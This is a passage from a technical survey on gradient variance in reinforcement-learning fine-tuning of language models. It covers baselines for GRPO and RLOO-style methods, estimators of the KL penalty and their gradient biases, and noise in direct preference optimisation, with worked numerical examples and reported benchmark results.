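| Optimal Token Baseline | 30.3% | 93.4% | 28.1% | 84.7% |

All the rival methods eventually collapsed, most of them within about 100 steps in the Python runs, while training with the token baseline stayed stable. It also stayed stable with responses of up to 16,000 tokens and with ten turns. Correcting for the mismatch between the probabilities used in generation and in training helped GRPO in the direct-answer runs but not in the Python runs, so the mismatch was probably not the only cause of collapse.

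The largest practical gain was needing fewer samples. Four responses per prompt gave results comparable to those from 32, and total token use fell by 66% for direct answers and 68% with Python.

The evidence that lower variance caused these gains is less direct, because Li and colleagues measured variance with the same approximation of gradient length that they used to build the baseline. They did compare this approximation with response length, a proxy from earlier work that takes less compute. Responses of equal length had very different estimated gradient lengths, and runs that used response length as the weight collapsed early.

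### Keeping the KL term and adapting the learning rate

*Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Sheng and Zheng, 2025) keeps one baseline per response but includes the KL penalty in the derivation. The formula for $b^*$ stays the same, except that the penalised reward replaces the raw one. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability and the penalty weight is 0.1, the penalised rewards are about 0.94 and 0.16, and the optimal baseline rises from 0.1 to 0.24. The paper's method, OBLR-PO, computes the weighted average from the other responses to the prompt, which avoids the bias from including a response's own reward. However, it requires computing the length of each response's full gradient, which the token baseline avoids.

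OBLR-PO also lowers the learning rate when the gradient is noisy. Huang and colleagues derive the rate that minimises an upper bound on the final loss. In terms of the noise scale $\nu$, the ratio of noise to signal in a single-response gradient, the rate for a batch of $N$ prompts is

$$\eta = \eta_0\,\frac{N}{N+\nu},$$

within fixed limits. If $\nu$ equals the number of prompts, the rate is half its maximum. Advantage whitening does roughly the opposite late in training.

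In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on maths with verifiable rewards, the optimal baseline had a noise scale of 13,400, compared with 14,300 for GRPO, 16,700 for RLOO and 17,400 for PPO. These figures are of the same order of magnitude as the rough estimate of 30,000 from the batch-size experiments. At a noise scale of 13,400, a batch of 512 prompts would get only 4% of the maximum rate, so the choice of $\eta_0$ and the limits matters a great deal.

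With a fixed learning rate, the optimal baseline scored 71.8% on MATH-500, against 70.6% for RLOO and 70.2% for GRPO. The adaptive rate raised its MATH-500 score to 72.2% but lowered its OlympiadBench accuracy from 25.7% to 24.6%. RLOO, ReMax and GRPO performed as well or better with the adaptive rate. The main comparisons don't isolate the effect of including the KL term.

### Shrinking towards the batch mean

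Other researchers accept expected reward as the target and try to estimate it better. *Shrinking the Variance* acknowledges that the true optimum depends on gradient length, but sets this aside because of the cost. Its baseline combines two averages, the mean reward $\hat\mu_{\text{prompt}}$ of the other responses to the same prompt and the mean reward $\hat\mu_{\text{batch}}$ of the other prompts:

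$$b = (1-\lambda)\,\hat\mu_{\text{prompt}} + \lambda\,\hat\mu_{\text{batch}}, \qquad \lambda \approx \frac{v}{v+s}.$$

Here $v$ is the variance of rewards within a prompt divided by the number of other responses, and $s$ is the variance of expected rewards between prompts. The approximation holds for large batches. Both quantities can be estimated from the data, so this baseline needs no tuning and adds almost no computation.

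Suppose rewards have a variance of 3 within each prompt and expected rewards have a variance of 4 between prompts. With four responses per prompt, $v=3/3=1$ and $\lambda=0.2$. If the other three responses average 6 and the other prompts average 3.5, the baseline is $0.8\times6+0.2\times3.5=5.5$. Its expected squared error is about 0.8, compared with 1 for the prompt mean and 4 for the batch mean. With two responses per prompt, shrinkage cuts the error from 3 to 1.7, but with 16 it makes almost no difference.

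In four training comparisons, gradient variance was 11%, 17%, 32% and 67% lower with the shrinkage baseline than with RLOO. The largest figure probably overstates the direct effect. If reward and gradient length were unrelated, even perfect knowledge of expected reward would cut RLOO's variance by at most 50% with two responses per prompt and 25% with four. The policies also differed between runs as training progressed, which could account for the rest of the reduction. Tests on saved checkpoints are better evidence, and in those the shrinkage baseline also brought the gradient closer to a reference gradient computed from many samples.

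The study includes one of the few tests of a new baseline with a learned preference reward. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on 179,000 prompts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model scoring its responses. Its win rate on the first version of the chat benchmark Arena-Hard was 56.7% with shrinkage and 55.3% with RLOO. On the second version the figures were 7.4% and 5.6%, and on creative writing 23.4% and 20.2%. Language models judge these benchmarks, so a preference for longer responses could explain part of the gain.

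### Remembering earlier results for each prompt

Xu and Ding's Single-stream Policy Optimization (SPO) generates only one response per prompt and computes the baseline from discounted counts of that prompt's past successes and failures. Suppose the counts are 6 and 2, so the baseline is 6/8 = 0.75. If the next response is wrong, its advantage is −0.75. SPO then multiplies the old counts by a discount factor, here 0.875, and adds the new failure. The counts become 5.25 and 2.75, which lowers the next baseline to 0.66. The discount factor is smaller when the policy has changed more since its last response to the prompt, so older results count for less.

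Xu and Ding trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve maths problems with Python. Across five benchmarks, the most common of 32 answers was correct 63.8% of the time with SPO and 60.4% with GRPO, but the average accuracy of individual answers was almost the same (56.0% and 55.7%). The tracker is not the only difference between the methods, because SPO also normalises advantages over the batch and favours prompts of medium difficulty. However, removing only the tracker caused a large drop in accuracy.

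Before training, SPO needs eight responses per prompt to initialise the counts, but it then never has to wait for a whole group to finish. Xu and Ding report that this makes collecting a batch 4.35 times faster, but the figure comes from a simulation in which the program starts 48 responses and keeps the first 24 to finish. Doing this in real training would favour responses that finish quickly and the prompts that produce them.

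### Borrowing from other prompts

Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, also use one response per prompt during training, but combine offline predictions with results from the rest of the batch. Before training, the reference model answers each prompt 32 or 64 times. If it succeeds with frequency $\hat p$, the predicted success rate of an improved policy is

$$\hat V = \frac{\hat p\,e^{1/\tau}}{1-\hat p+\hat p\,e^{1/\tau}}.$$

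A large $\tau$ describes a policy close to the reference model, and a small one describes a policy that has learned to get more reward. At each step, BASIS picks the $\tau$ that best fits the current batch. With $\hat p=0.2$ and $\tau=1$, the prediction is 0.40. BASIS then multiplies this by a factor that compares the rewards of the other prompts with their predictions. If those rewards are 5% higher than predicted, the baseline becomes 0.42.

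On a fixed policy, these baselines had 69% lower squared error than the batch mean used by REINFORCE++, and lower error than the mean of eight responses. In training with GRPO's objective, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 47.3% on seven maths benchmarks with BASIS, compared with 47.1% for eight-response GRPO and 43.1% for REINFORCE++. But with GSPO's objective, BASIS scored 48.1%, below eight-response GSPO (50.2%) and the REINFORCE++ version (49.5%).

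The claimed time saving comes from running fewer steps. BASIS took 8.3 hours for 150 steps, while GRPO took 15.5 hours for 300. At 300 steps, BASIS took 16.6 hours. Its offline stage also generated about 1.1 million responses, compared with 76,800 in the 150-step run. Gong and colleagues report that this stage took a few hours and that later runs can reuse the results, so the method makes most sense for developers who train on the same prompts repeatedly.

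### Reading the baseline from the policy

POISE, a method from Choi and colleagues, needs neither large groups of responses nor a long offline stage. It uses a small linear model to predict each response's baseline from the other response to the same prompt. The model's inputs are the policy's internal states near the end of the prompt and the reasoning, and measures of how uncertain the policy's token choices were. It keeps learning from recent responses and adds very little computation.

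The experiments used verifiable tasks from six domains, including maths, code and science. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, POISE averaged 58.1% over 17 benchmarks, compared with 56.8% for DAPO with eight responses per prompt and 56.4% for RLOO with two. With a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, POISE averaged 49.9%, DAPO 48.0% and RLOO 48.3%. POISE also had lower gradient variance than RLOO, by an indirect measure based on the optimiser's records.

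In a separate maths experiment, each baseline was predicted from the response it applied to. Average accuracy fell from 50.1% to 40.7% because the baseline was no longer independent of the response.

### What a learned preference reward would change

The formula for $b^*$ applies to any reward, but several of the shortcuts depend on rewards being 0 or 1. For such rewards, a success rate of 0.8 determines the variance, $0.8\times0.2=0.16$, whereas an average preference score does not determine the variance. For preference scores, BASIS must therefore estimate the variance separately, and SPO must replace its counts with a moving average. SPO also requires each prompt to appear several times. Preference training often makes only one pass through the data, which would leave SPO's tracker with only its initial estimate.

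Arbitrary offsets are a particular problem for BASIS because its correction is multiplicative. Suppose the scores have a mean of zero and similar variances, and every response then improves by one point. Prompts with positive predictions push the factor up and prompts with negative predictions push it down, so it stays close to 1 and does not reflect the improvement. Only the choice of $\tau$ can then correct for it. Gong and colleagues standardised the scores in a small test on human preferences for helpful and harmless responses. BASIS reached a higher training reward than REINFORCE and REINFORCE++, but the test included no independent judgement of the responses.

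Shrinkage still works when the reward model's scores have the same offset on every prompt, but it would help less if the offset varied between prompts. In the earlier example, raising the variance between prompts from 4 to 16 lowers $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 0.06, so the baseline stays close to RLOO's. POISE would have to learn these offsets from the policy's internal states, and Choi and colleagues leave open whether it can predict graded, noisier rewards.

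Weighting by gradient length can also let one overrated response raise the baseline too far. In the earlier group with scores of 4, 5, 6 and 50, the last might be an unusual response that the reward model badly overrates. If its squared gradient length is three times that of each of the others, the weighted baseline is 27.5, compared with a plain mean of 16.25. The higher baseline weakens the push towards the overrated response but roughly doubles the push against the other three.

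No valid baseline can correct a reward model that consistently overrates such responses. Li and colleagues' stable runs without a KL penalty therefore don't justify dropping the penalty when the reward comes from a learned model.

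## A less noisy KL penalty: the Rao-Blackwellised estimator

The KL penalty helps keep a policy from exploiting its reward model, but estimating the penalty adds noise to the gradient. Its exact value is an average over every possible response, so training programs estimate it from the same few responses they use for the reward. The noise is multiplied by the penalty weight $\beta$, so it matters most in runs that need a strong penalty.

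### Estimating the divergence at one token

Let $\delta=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ be the sampled token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. John Schulman popularised three estimates of the KL divergence in a blog post:

$$k_1=-\log\delta,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log\delta)^2,\qquad k_3=\delta-1-\log\delta.$$

The first, $k_1$, is the plain log-ratio in PPO's penalty. It is correct on average, but individual estimates can be negative even though the true divergence never is. AlpacaFarm, a research toolkit for preference training, replaces negative values with zero. According to *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023), this reduces variance but introduces bias.

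Schulman's $k_3$ is never negative and still has the right average. It adds to $k_1$ a control variate, $\delta-1$, whose average is known to be zero because $\delta$ averages 1 over tokens sampled from the policy. $\delta-1$ also tends to be high when $k_1$ is low, so their fluctuations partly cancel.

Suppose the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference model gives each 0.5. The true divergence is $0.9\times0.588-0.1\times1.609=0.368$.

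| Estimate | If the likely token is sampled | If the unlikely token is sampled | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | 0.66 |
| $k_1$, negatives set to zero | 0.588 | 0 | 0.529 | 0.18 |
| $k_2$ | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 | 0.34 |
| $k_3$ | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 | 0.67 |
| Rao-Blackwellised | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0 |

Here $k_3$ is slightly noisier than $k_1$, because it adds too much of the control variate $\delta-1$. Adding 0.49 times $\delta-1$ to $k_1$ would remove all the noise, but only because this example has just two outcomes. In general, the best multiple depends on the two models and has to be estimated.

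### Summing over the vocabulary

The last row of the table needs no sampling at this token. Both models calculate a probability for every token in the vocabulary anyway, so a program can add up the exact divergence at each position:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_{\mathrm{RB}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}K_t,\qquad K_t=\sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

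Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, proposed this estimator for RLHF. The name comes from the statisticians C. R. Rao and David Blackwell, who independently showed in the 1940s that averaging out part of an estimate's randomness can improve it. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, gives the short proof. If $S$ is an estimate and $T$ is some of the information behind it, then

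$$\mathrm{Var}(S)=\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[S\mid T]\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(S\mid T)\big].$$

If $S$ is the log-ratio at one token and $T$ is the text before it, replacing $S$ with $\mathbb{E}[S\mid T]$ keeps the average the same and removes the variance from sampling that token. Some noise remains because the preceding text is still a random sample.

This argument covers each token separately. Amini and colleagues also claim as a theorem that the variance of the whole sum never exceeds that of the plain estimate, but this is not true in general. Their proof replaces terms from separately drawn responses with terms from a single response, which ignores how a response's tokens depend on each other.

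An extension of the two-token example shows that the Rao-Blackwellised estimate can have higher variance than the plain one. Suppose the likely token leads to text on which the models agree, while the unlikely one leads to a second token that the policy always picks and the reference model picks one time in nine. Either response is then 1.8 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, so the plain estimate is always 0.588 and has no variance. The Rao-Blackwellised estimate is 0.368 for one response and 2.565 for the other. This exact cancellation is unlikely in a real language model, but the reduction in variance still has to be measured.

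The extra arithmetic is small, since producing each probability already takes far more work than adding it to a sum. Memory is the bigger problem. With a vocabulary of 128,000, a 1,000-token response yields 128 million probabilities from each model, about 256 megabytes at 16-bit precision, while the plain estimate needs only 1,000 of them. Paxton's reasons why the method is not yet standard in RLHF include the overhead of handling the whole vocabulary, the inertia of large existing codebases, and current baselines that work well enough.

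### Measurements on film reviews

Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on a GPT-2 model trained to write film reviews. They used DPO to steer it towards positive reviews, then sampled 4,000 continuations for each of 512 short prompts. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the estimated divergence between the tuned and original models.

| Estimator | 1 response per prompt | 10 responses per prompt |
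|---|---|---|
| Plain log-ratio ($k_1$) | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Always positive ($k_3$) | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Control variate with the best multiple | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Rao-Blackwellised | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

With one response per prompt, the Rao-Blackwellised estimator cut the variance roughly in half, about as much as doubling the number of responses would. The always-positive estimator was 16 times as noisy as the plain one, and its average was too low even though it is unbiased in theory.

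The noise comes from rare responses. At a divergence of 6.76, a typical response is several hundred times as likely under the tuned model as under the original, so its $\delta$ is close to zero. The true average of $\delta$ is 1 only because a few negative reviews, which the tuned model almost never writes, have enormous values. The shortfall of 0.48 means the sampled values averaged about 0.52. Amini and colleagues attribute this low average to numerical instability, but a sample that misses most of these negative reviews would have the same effect.

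These figures come from applying $k_3$ to whole responses. GRPO applies it to one token at a time, where the ratios are much less extreme, so the experiment probably overstates how noisy $k_3$ is in GRPO.

### Effects on training

Training needs the gradient of the divergence. Amini and colleagues estimate it with

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\nabla_\theta K_t + K_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{<t}\mid x)\Big].$$

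The first term moves the policy's distribution over token $t$ closer to the reference model's. The second makes earlier tokens less likely if they lead to text where the two models' distributions differ.

In one experiment, GPT-2 was trained with RLOO five times with each estimator, using a sentiment classifier's score as the reward. The reward and the final divergence both varied widely between runs with the plain estimator, while all five runs with the Rao-Blackwellised estimator reached a high reward at a moderate divergence.

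They then trained 18 models with each estimator, at penalty weights from 0.01 to 0.1, and looked for results that no other model beat on both reward and divergence. The Rao-Blackwellised estimator produced 76% of these results, and 95% of those with a divergence below 5. Both shares were significantly above chance. However, with only 18 models per estimator, the two percentages cannot both be right if each model contributes one point. The results therefore probably include several checkpoints from the same runs, which are not independent evidence.

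In this rare case, a less noisy estimator made training steadier and also improved its outcome. But GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, a sentiment classifier is a much simpler reward than a model of human preferences, and nobody judged whether the reviews were good.

The estimator also needs care in PPO, which calculates the penalty once and then treats it as a fixed part of each token's reward. In the example, replacing the log-ratio with the exact divergence would give both tokens the same penalty of 0.368, so the penalty would act like a baseline at that position and favour neither choice. Amini and colleagues warn against this substitution, which drops $\nabla_\theta K_t$ from the gradient.

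### When a good estimate gives a wrong gradient

The same problem affects $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$. The gradient of an average over the policy's own samples has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[k]=\mathbb{E}\big[k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta k\big].$$

The first part comes from changes in how often the policy picks each token, and the second from changes in the estimate itself. A program that puts $k$ in the reward computes only the first part, while one that adds $k$ to the loss and differentiates it computes only the second. An accurate estimate of the divergence can therefore produce the wrong gradient, as Tang and Munos (2025) point out in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*.

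In the two-token example, the true gradient with respect to the likely token's logit is 0.198. Training subtracts a multiple of this gradient, which moves the policy back towards the reference model. The last column gives results from *A Comedy of Estimators*, in which Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on maths with verifiable rewards.

| Use of the estimate | Gradient from likely token | Gradient from unlikely token | Average | Training result |
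|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | 0.059 | 1.449 | 0.198 | Stable, most accurate |
| $k_2$ as a loss | 0.059 | 1.449 | 0.198 | Not tested |
| $k_3$ as a loss | 0.044 | 3.600 | 0.400 | Stable, less accurate |
| $k_1$ as a loss | 0.100 | −0.900 | 0 | Unstable at some penalty weights |
| $k_3$ in the reward | 0.014 | −2.152 | −0.202 | Partial or complete collapse |

$k_1$ doesn't restrain the policy when used as a loss. Differentiating it removes the reference model's probability and leaves only $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which averages zero and adds noise. Using $k_3$ in the reward is worse, because in this example it pushes the policy away from the reference model. $k_2$ gives the wrong value for the KL, but its gradient as a loss is exactly right.

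GRPO uses $k_3$ as a loss. On average, the gradient of this loss is that of the divergence in the opposite direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which weights tokens by the reference model's probabilities instead of the policy's. This average gradient comes entirely from the control variate, $\delta-1$. Tang and Munos note that multiplying $\delta-1$ by a different number would leave the average estimate unchanged but change the strength of the penalty, and multiplying it by zero would remove the penalty altogether.

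*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights that the two forms place on a sampled token's log-probability gradient. The correct weight is $-\log\delta$, and GRPO's is $1-\delta$. They are nearly equal when the policy is close to the reference model. If the policy makes a token 100 times as likely as the reference model does, the correct weight is 4.6 and GRPO's is 0.99, and GRPO's can never exceed 1. If the policy makes it 100 times less likely, the weights are −4.6 and −99. GRPO's penalty is therefore weak against tokens the policy overuses, which is a common form of over-optimisation. It can also produce very large updates when the policy samples a token it has made very unlikely.

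Hu and colleagues chose differently for REINFORCE++. The version with one response per prompt puts $k_1$ in the reward, as PPO does, and the version that subtracts a group mean uses $k_2$ as a loss. They suggest that some methods must keep resetting the reference model because $k_3$ is unstable. That explanation is doubtful, because Liu and colleagues report that ProRL, which relies on such resets, uses $k_2$.

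### How much the choice matters in practice

Shah and colleagues compared the two stable options at a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.05$ and found that models trained with $k_1$ in the reward were more accurate than those trained with $k_3$ as a loss. For Qwen, the relative gain was 6% on maths and 19% on science questions unlike its training data. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. But both methods did better with a weaker penalty, and the same $\beta$ does not restrain the policy equally in the two forms, so part of the gap may reflect the strength of the penalty rather than the bias in its gradient.

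When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths, also with verifiable rewards, the correct gradient and GRPO's version reached similar rewards at the same divergence. This was probably because the policy stayed close to the reference model, where the two directions of KL are nearly equal. The choice of gradient mattered much more when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while GRPO's version barely reduced it. Preference training can produce small or large divergences. The failed summarisation runs, with divergences of about 50 and 85, were probably far enough from the reference model for the choice to matter.

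Even $k_2$ gives only part of the gradient when used as a token-by-token loss. It includes the divergence at each token but leaves out how the choice of that token affects the divergence later in the response. Putting $k_1$ in the reward can include this effect, because each token's weight then counts the penalties on all later tokens. In the imitation experiment, accounting for later tokens reduced the divergence faster than the best token-by-token loss did. Subtracting a leave-one-out baseline from the KL term, or dropping the penalties on earlier tokens, made the reduction faster still.

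Reusing older responses adds another error. PPO's probability ratio reweights a penalty in the reward, but programs that use a separate KL loss usually omit this correction, as Liu and colleagues point out. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that without the correction even $k_2$ has a biased gradient, though generally a less biased one than $k_1$ or $k_3$. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, study which weights restore the exact gradient for each form of the penalty. For whole responses, however, the correct weight is a product of many token ratios, so removing the bias can reintroduce a lot of variance.

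## Gradient noise in direct preference optimisation

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023 as a simpler alternative to PPO. It trains on pairs of responses that people or a reward model have already ranked, so the standard version generates no text during training and uses no value network. It also needs no separate estimate of the KL penalty, because its loss includes the reference model. These differences remove much of the randomness in PPO and RLOO, but the remaining randomness can still make a run unstable.

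### The loss and its gradient

The policy that maximises the penalised reward gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can calculate $Z(x)$, which is a sum over all possible responses. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is $\beta$ times the margin

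$$\Delta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},$$

which measures how much more the policy favours the preferred response $y_w$ over the rejected one $y_l$ than the reference model does. An ordinary language model calculates these log-probabilities exactly, whereas a diffusion language model has to estimate them.

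DPO minimises $L=-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, and the reference model is fixed, so

$$\nabla_\theta L=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

Each update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with strength $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. At $\beta=0.1$, this coefficient starts at 0.05, because the policy begins as a copy of the reference model and so $\Delta=0$. The coefficient shrinks towards zero as the policy learns the pair. It rises if the policy shifts towards the rejected response, but never exceeds 0.1.

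### What the bound leaves open

The bound protects DPO from outlying reward scores. In the earlier batch where one response scored 100, normalisation gave that response an advantage of about 30. DPO uses only the order of the two responses, so the size of the gap between their scores has no effect.

Lowering $\beta$ doesn't make the gradient less noisy relative to its signal, because at the start of training, halving $\beta$ halves both. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, measured the first gradients of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at values of $\beta$ that differed by a factor of up to 20. The size of the gradients divided by $\beta$ was constant to within about 2%. AdamW cancels much of this scaling in its updates, except at very small values of $\beta$.

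The bound also does not limit the size of the difference between the two log-probability gradients. As in other policy-gradient methods, long responses and unlikely tokens tend to make this difference larger. A fixed dataset may contain many tokens that the policy would almost never choose, whereas such tokens are rare in RLOO because the policy samples the responses itself.

Mislabelled pairs can get more weight than correct ones. Suppose the policy has learned to favour better responses by a margin of 20. A correctly labelled pair then has a coefficient of 0.012. If the label is reversed, the margin is −20 and the coefficient is 0.088, about seven times as large. Among otherwise similar pairs, if 12% of the labels were wrong, they would cancel the effect of the correct ones. Small batches make this worse, because a single mislabelled pair can dominate an update.

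The loss curve does not reliably show how far the policy has moved, because the loss depends only on the product $\beta\Delta$. Kruzhilov compared two runs on UltraFeedback, a dataset of ranked responses. One run used twice the $\beta$ and half the learning rate of the other. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their KL divergences from the reference model differed by a factor of about three, and their length-corrected win rates on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval differed by about 14 percentage points.

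### Pairing as a baseline

DPO has no explicit baseline, but pairing does the same job. If two sampled responses have log-probability gradients $u_1$ and $u_2$, the RLOO estimate is

$$\hat g=\tfrac12\big[R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2)\big]\,(u_1-u_2).$$

DPO uses the same difference of gradients but replaces half the reward difference with its own coefficient. A shared offset in the rewards affects neither method. Subtracting one gradient from the other also cancels whatever the two have in common, so if both responses begin with the same ten tokens, those tokens contribute nothing to the update.

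RLOO weights each pair by the difference in rewards, whereas DPO starts by weighting all pairs equally. With rewards of 5.00 and 5.03, RLOO gives the pair a weight of 0.015, and with rewards of 6 and 50 it gives 22. DPO starts with 0.05 for both pairs. In this respect it resembles GRPO with two responses per prompt, whose normalised advantages are always −1 and 1 if the rewards differ. On freshly sampled pairs, DPO's first gradient is exactly $\beta$ times GRPO's, leaving aside GRPO's KL penalty. DPO therefore shares GRPO's weakness with near-ties, where the label may be little better than chance.

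*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) handles near-ties by multiplying the margin by $2\hat p-1$, where $\hat p$ is the estimated probability that the preferred response is really better. At $\hat p=0.6$, the starting coefficient falls from 0.05 to 0.01, and at $\hat p=0.5$ the pair has no effect.

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) shows that, for larger groups with right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO without clipping averages the differences between correct and incorrect responses. GRPO's gradient therefore combines the same terms as DPO's, with different positive weights. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) similarly rewrites GRPO's objective as a contrast over all pairs of correct and incorrect responses.

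The weights still matter, as *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) shows with an example. When two responses with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6 form a GRPO group, their advantages differ by 2. Adding responses with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2 to the group reduces that difference to about 0.9. In DPO, a pair's weight depends only on that pair.

Using more pairs per prompt should reduce noise, but it may not improve the model. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths with verifiable rewards. Averaging the DPO loss over every combination of a correct and an incorrect response, instead of using one random pair, hardly changed the validation reward, though they did not measure gradient variance.

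### The cost of fixed responses

With a fixed dataset, the only randomness in the gradient comes from which pairs enter each batch, apart from minor effects such as dropout. A full pass through the data would give the exact gradient of the DPO loss. But that is not the gradient of the expected reward, and Lanchantin and colleagues note that a lower loss does not guarantee a higher reward. DPO avoids the noise of sampling responses from the policy during training, but the responses in its dataset differ from those the policy now generates.

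Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) point out in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* that multiplying the probabilities of both responses by the same number leaves the DPO loss unchanged. For example, if the preferred response's probability falls from 0.02 to 0.0002 and the rejected one's from 0.01 to 0.0001, the loss stays the same, even though the lost probability has gone to responses that nobody has compared. A KL penalty estimated from the policy's own responses could detect this shift.

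Lanchantin and colleagues tested how much fresh responses help. They kept the DPO loss and varied how often they updated the model that generated the pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model ranked the chat responses, and an automatic checker marked the maths answers. The table gives the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval and the Arena-Hard score, both judged by GPT-4, and accuracy on MATH-500.

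| Training | AlpacaEval (preference reward) | Arena-Hard (preference reward) | MATH-500 (verifiable reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 32.0 | 47.4% |
| DPO, fixed responses | 53.2% | 39.4 | 53.7% |
| DPO, generator updated every 10 steps | 81.6% | 61.1 | 57.2% |
| DPO, generator updated every step | 83.1% | 62.8 | 58.7% |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 59.1 | 58.1% |

Fixed responses gave much worse results, especially on chat, although they added no new sampling noise during training. Updating the generator every ten steps was almost as good as updating it every step, so the responses did not have to come from the latest policy. On chat, however, updating it only every 100 steps made training too unstable. The online runs also tended to produce longer responses, which the reward model favoured, and the benchmarks' corrections may not fully remove that effect.

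DPO's respectable win rates in the Cohere study are consistent with these results, because training on fixed pairs can still greatly improve the starting model.

### Selecting prompts by preference variance

Not all pairs in a fixed dataset are equally useful. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, propose choosing prompts by how strongly the policy's preferences differ between pairs of its own responses. If $p_\theta(x;y_i,y_j)=\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ is the implied probability that $y_i$ is better than $y_j$, the preference variance is

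$$\mathrm{PVar}_\theta[x]=\mathrm{Var}_{y_i,y_j\sim\pi_\theta}\big[p_\theta(x;y_i,y_j)\big].$$

Preference variance is zero if every comparison is a toss-up and approaches its maximum of 0.25 if every comparison is nearly certain. Despite the name, it does not measure gradient noise. A prompt with high variance has clear differences between its responses, so it should provide a stronger signal.

Guo and colleagues derive the bound

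$$\|\nabla_\theta L\|\le 8\beta\,|y|\,\gamma\;\mathrm{PVar}_\theta[x]^{1/3},$$

where $|y|$ is the maximum response length and $\gamma$ limits how strongly the parameters affect the model's outputs. The proof separates pairs whose preference probability is close to one half from the rest. The policy's own samples contribute little in the first group, because swapping the two responses almost cancels their gradients. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far from its mean, shows that the second group is small when the variance is small.

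The bound does not cover DPO on labelled pairs. When training starts, the policy equals the reference model, so every implied probability is one half and the preference variance is zero. The bound then requires a gradient of zero, but a labelled pair has a coefficient of 0.05 and generally a non-zero gradient. The proof assumes that both responses are independent samples from the policy in random order, whereas in labelled pairs the better response always comes first.

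Guo and colleagues estimated preference variance with an external reward model, which avoids zero variance at the start. They generated five responses per prompt, split each dataset by the estimate, and trained separate models on the top half, the bottom half and a random half. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval when the reward model chose the preferred and rejected responses.

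| Model and prompts | Top half | Random half | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Mistral 7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

The top half did best every time, but the standard errors were typically 1 to 2 points, so the differences on UltraFeedback could be due to chance. In further tests, selection by preference variance beat selection by the largest reward gap in all six combinations of dataset and reward model, by 0.4 to 2.1 points. The paper also reports that this advantage grows when the reward model is weaker, but its figures don't show a clear trend.

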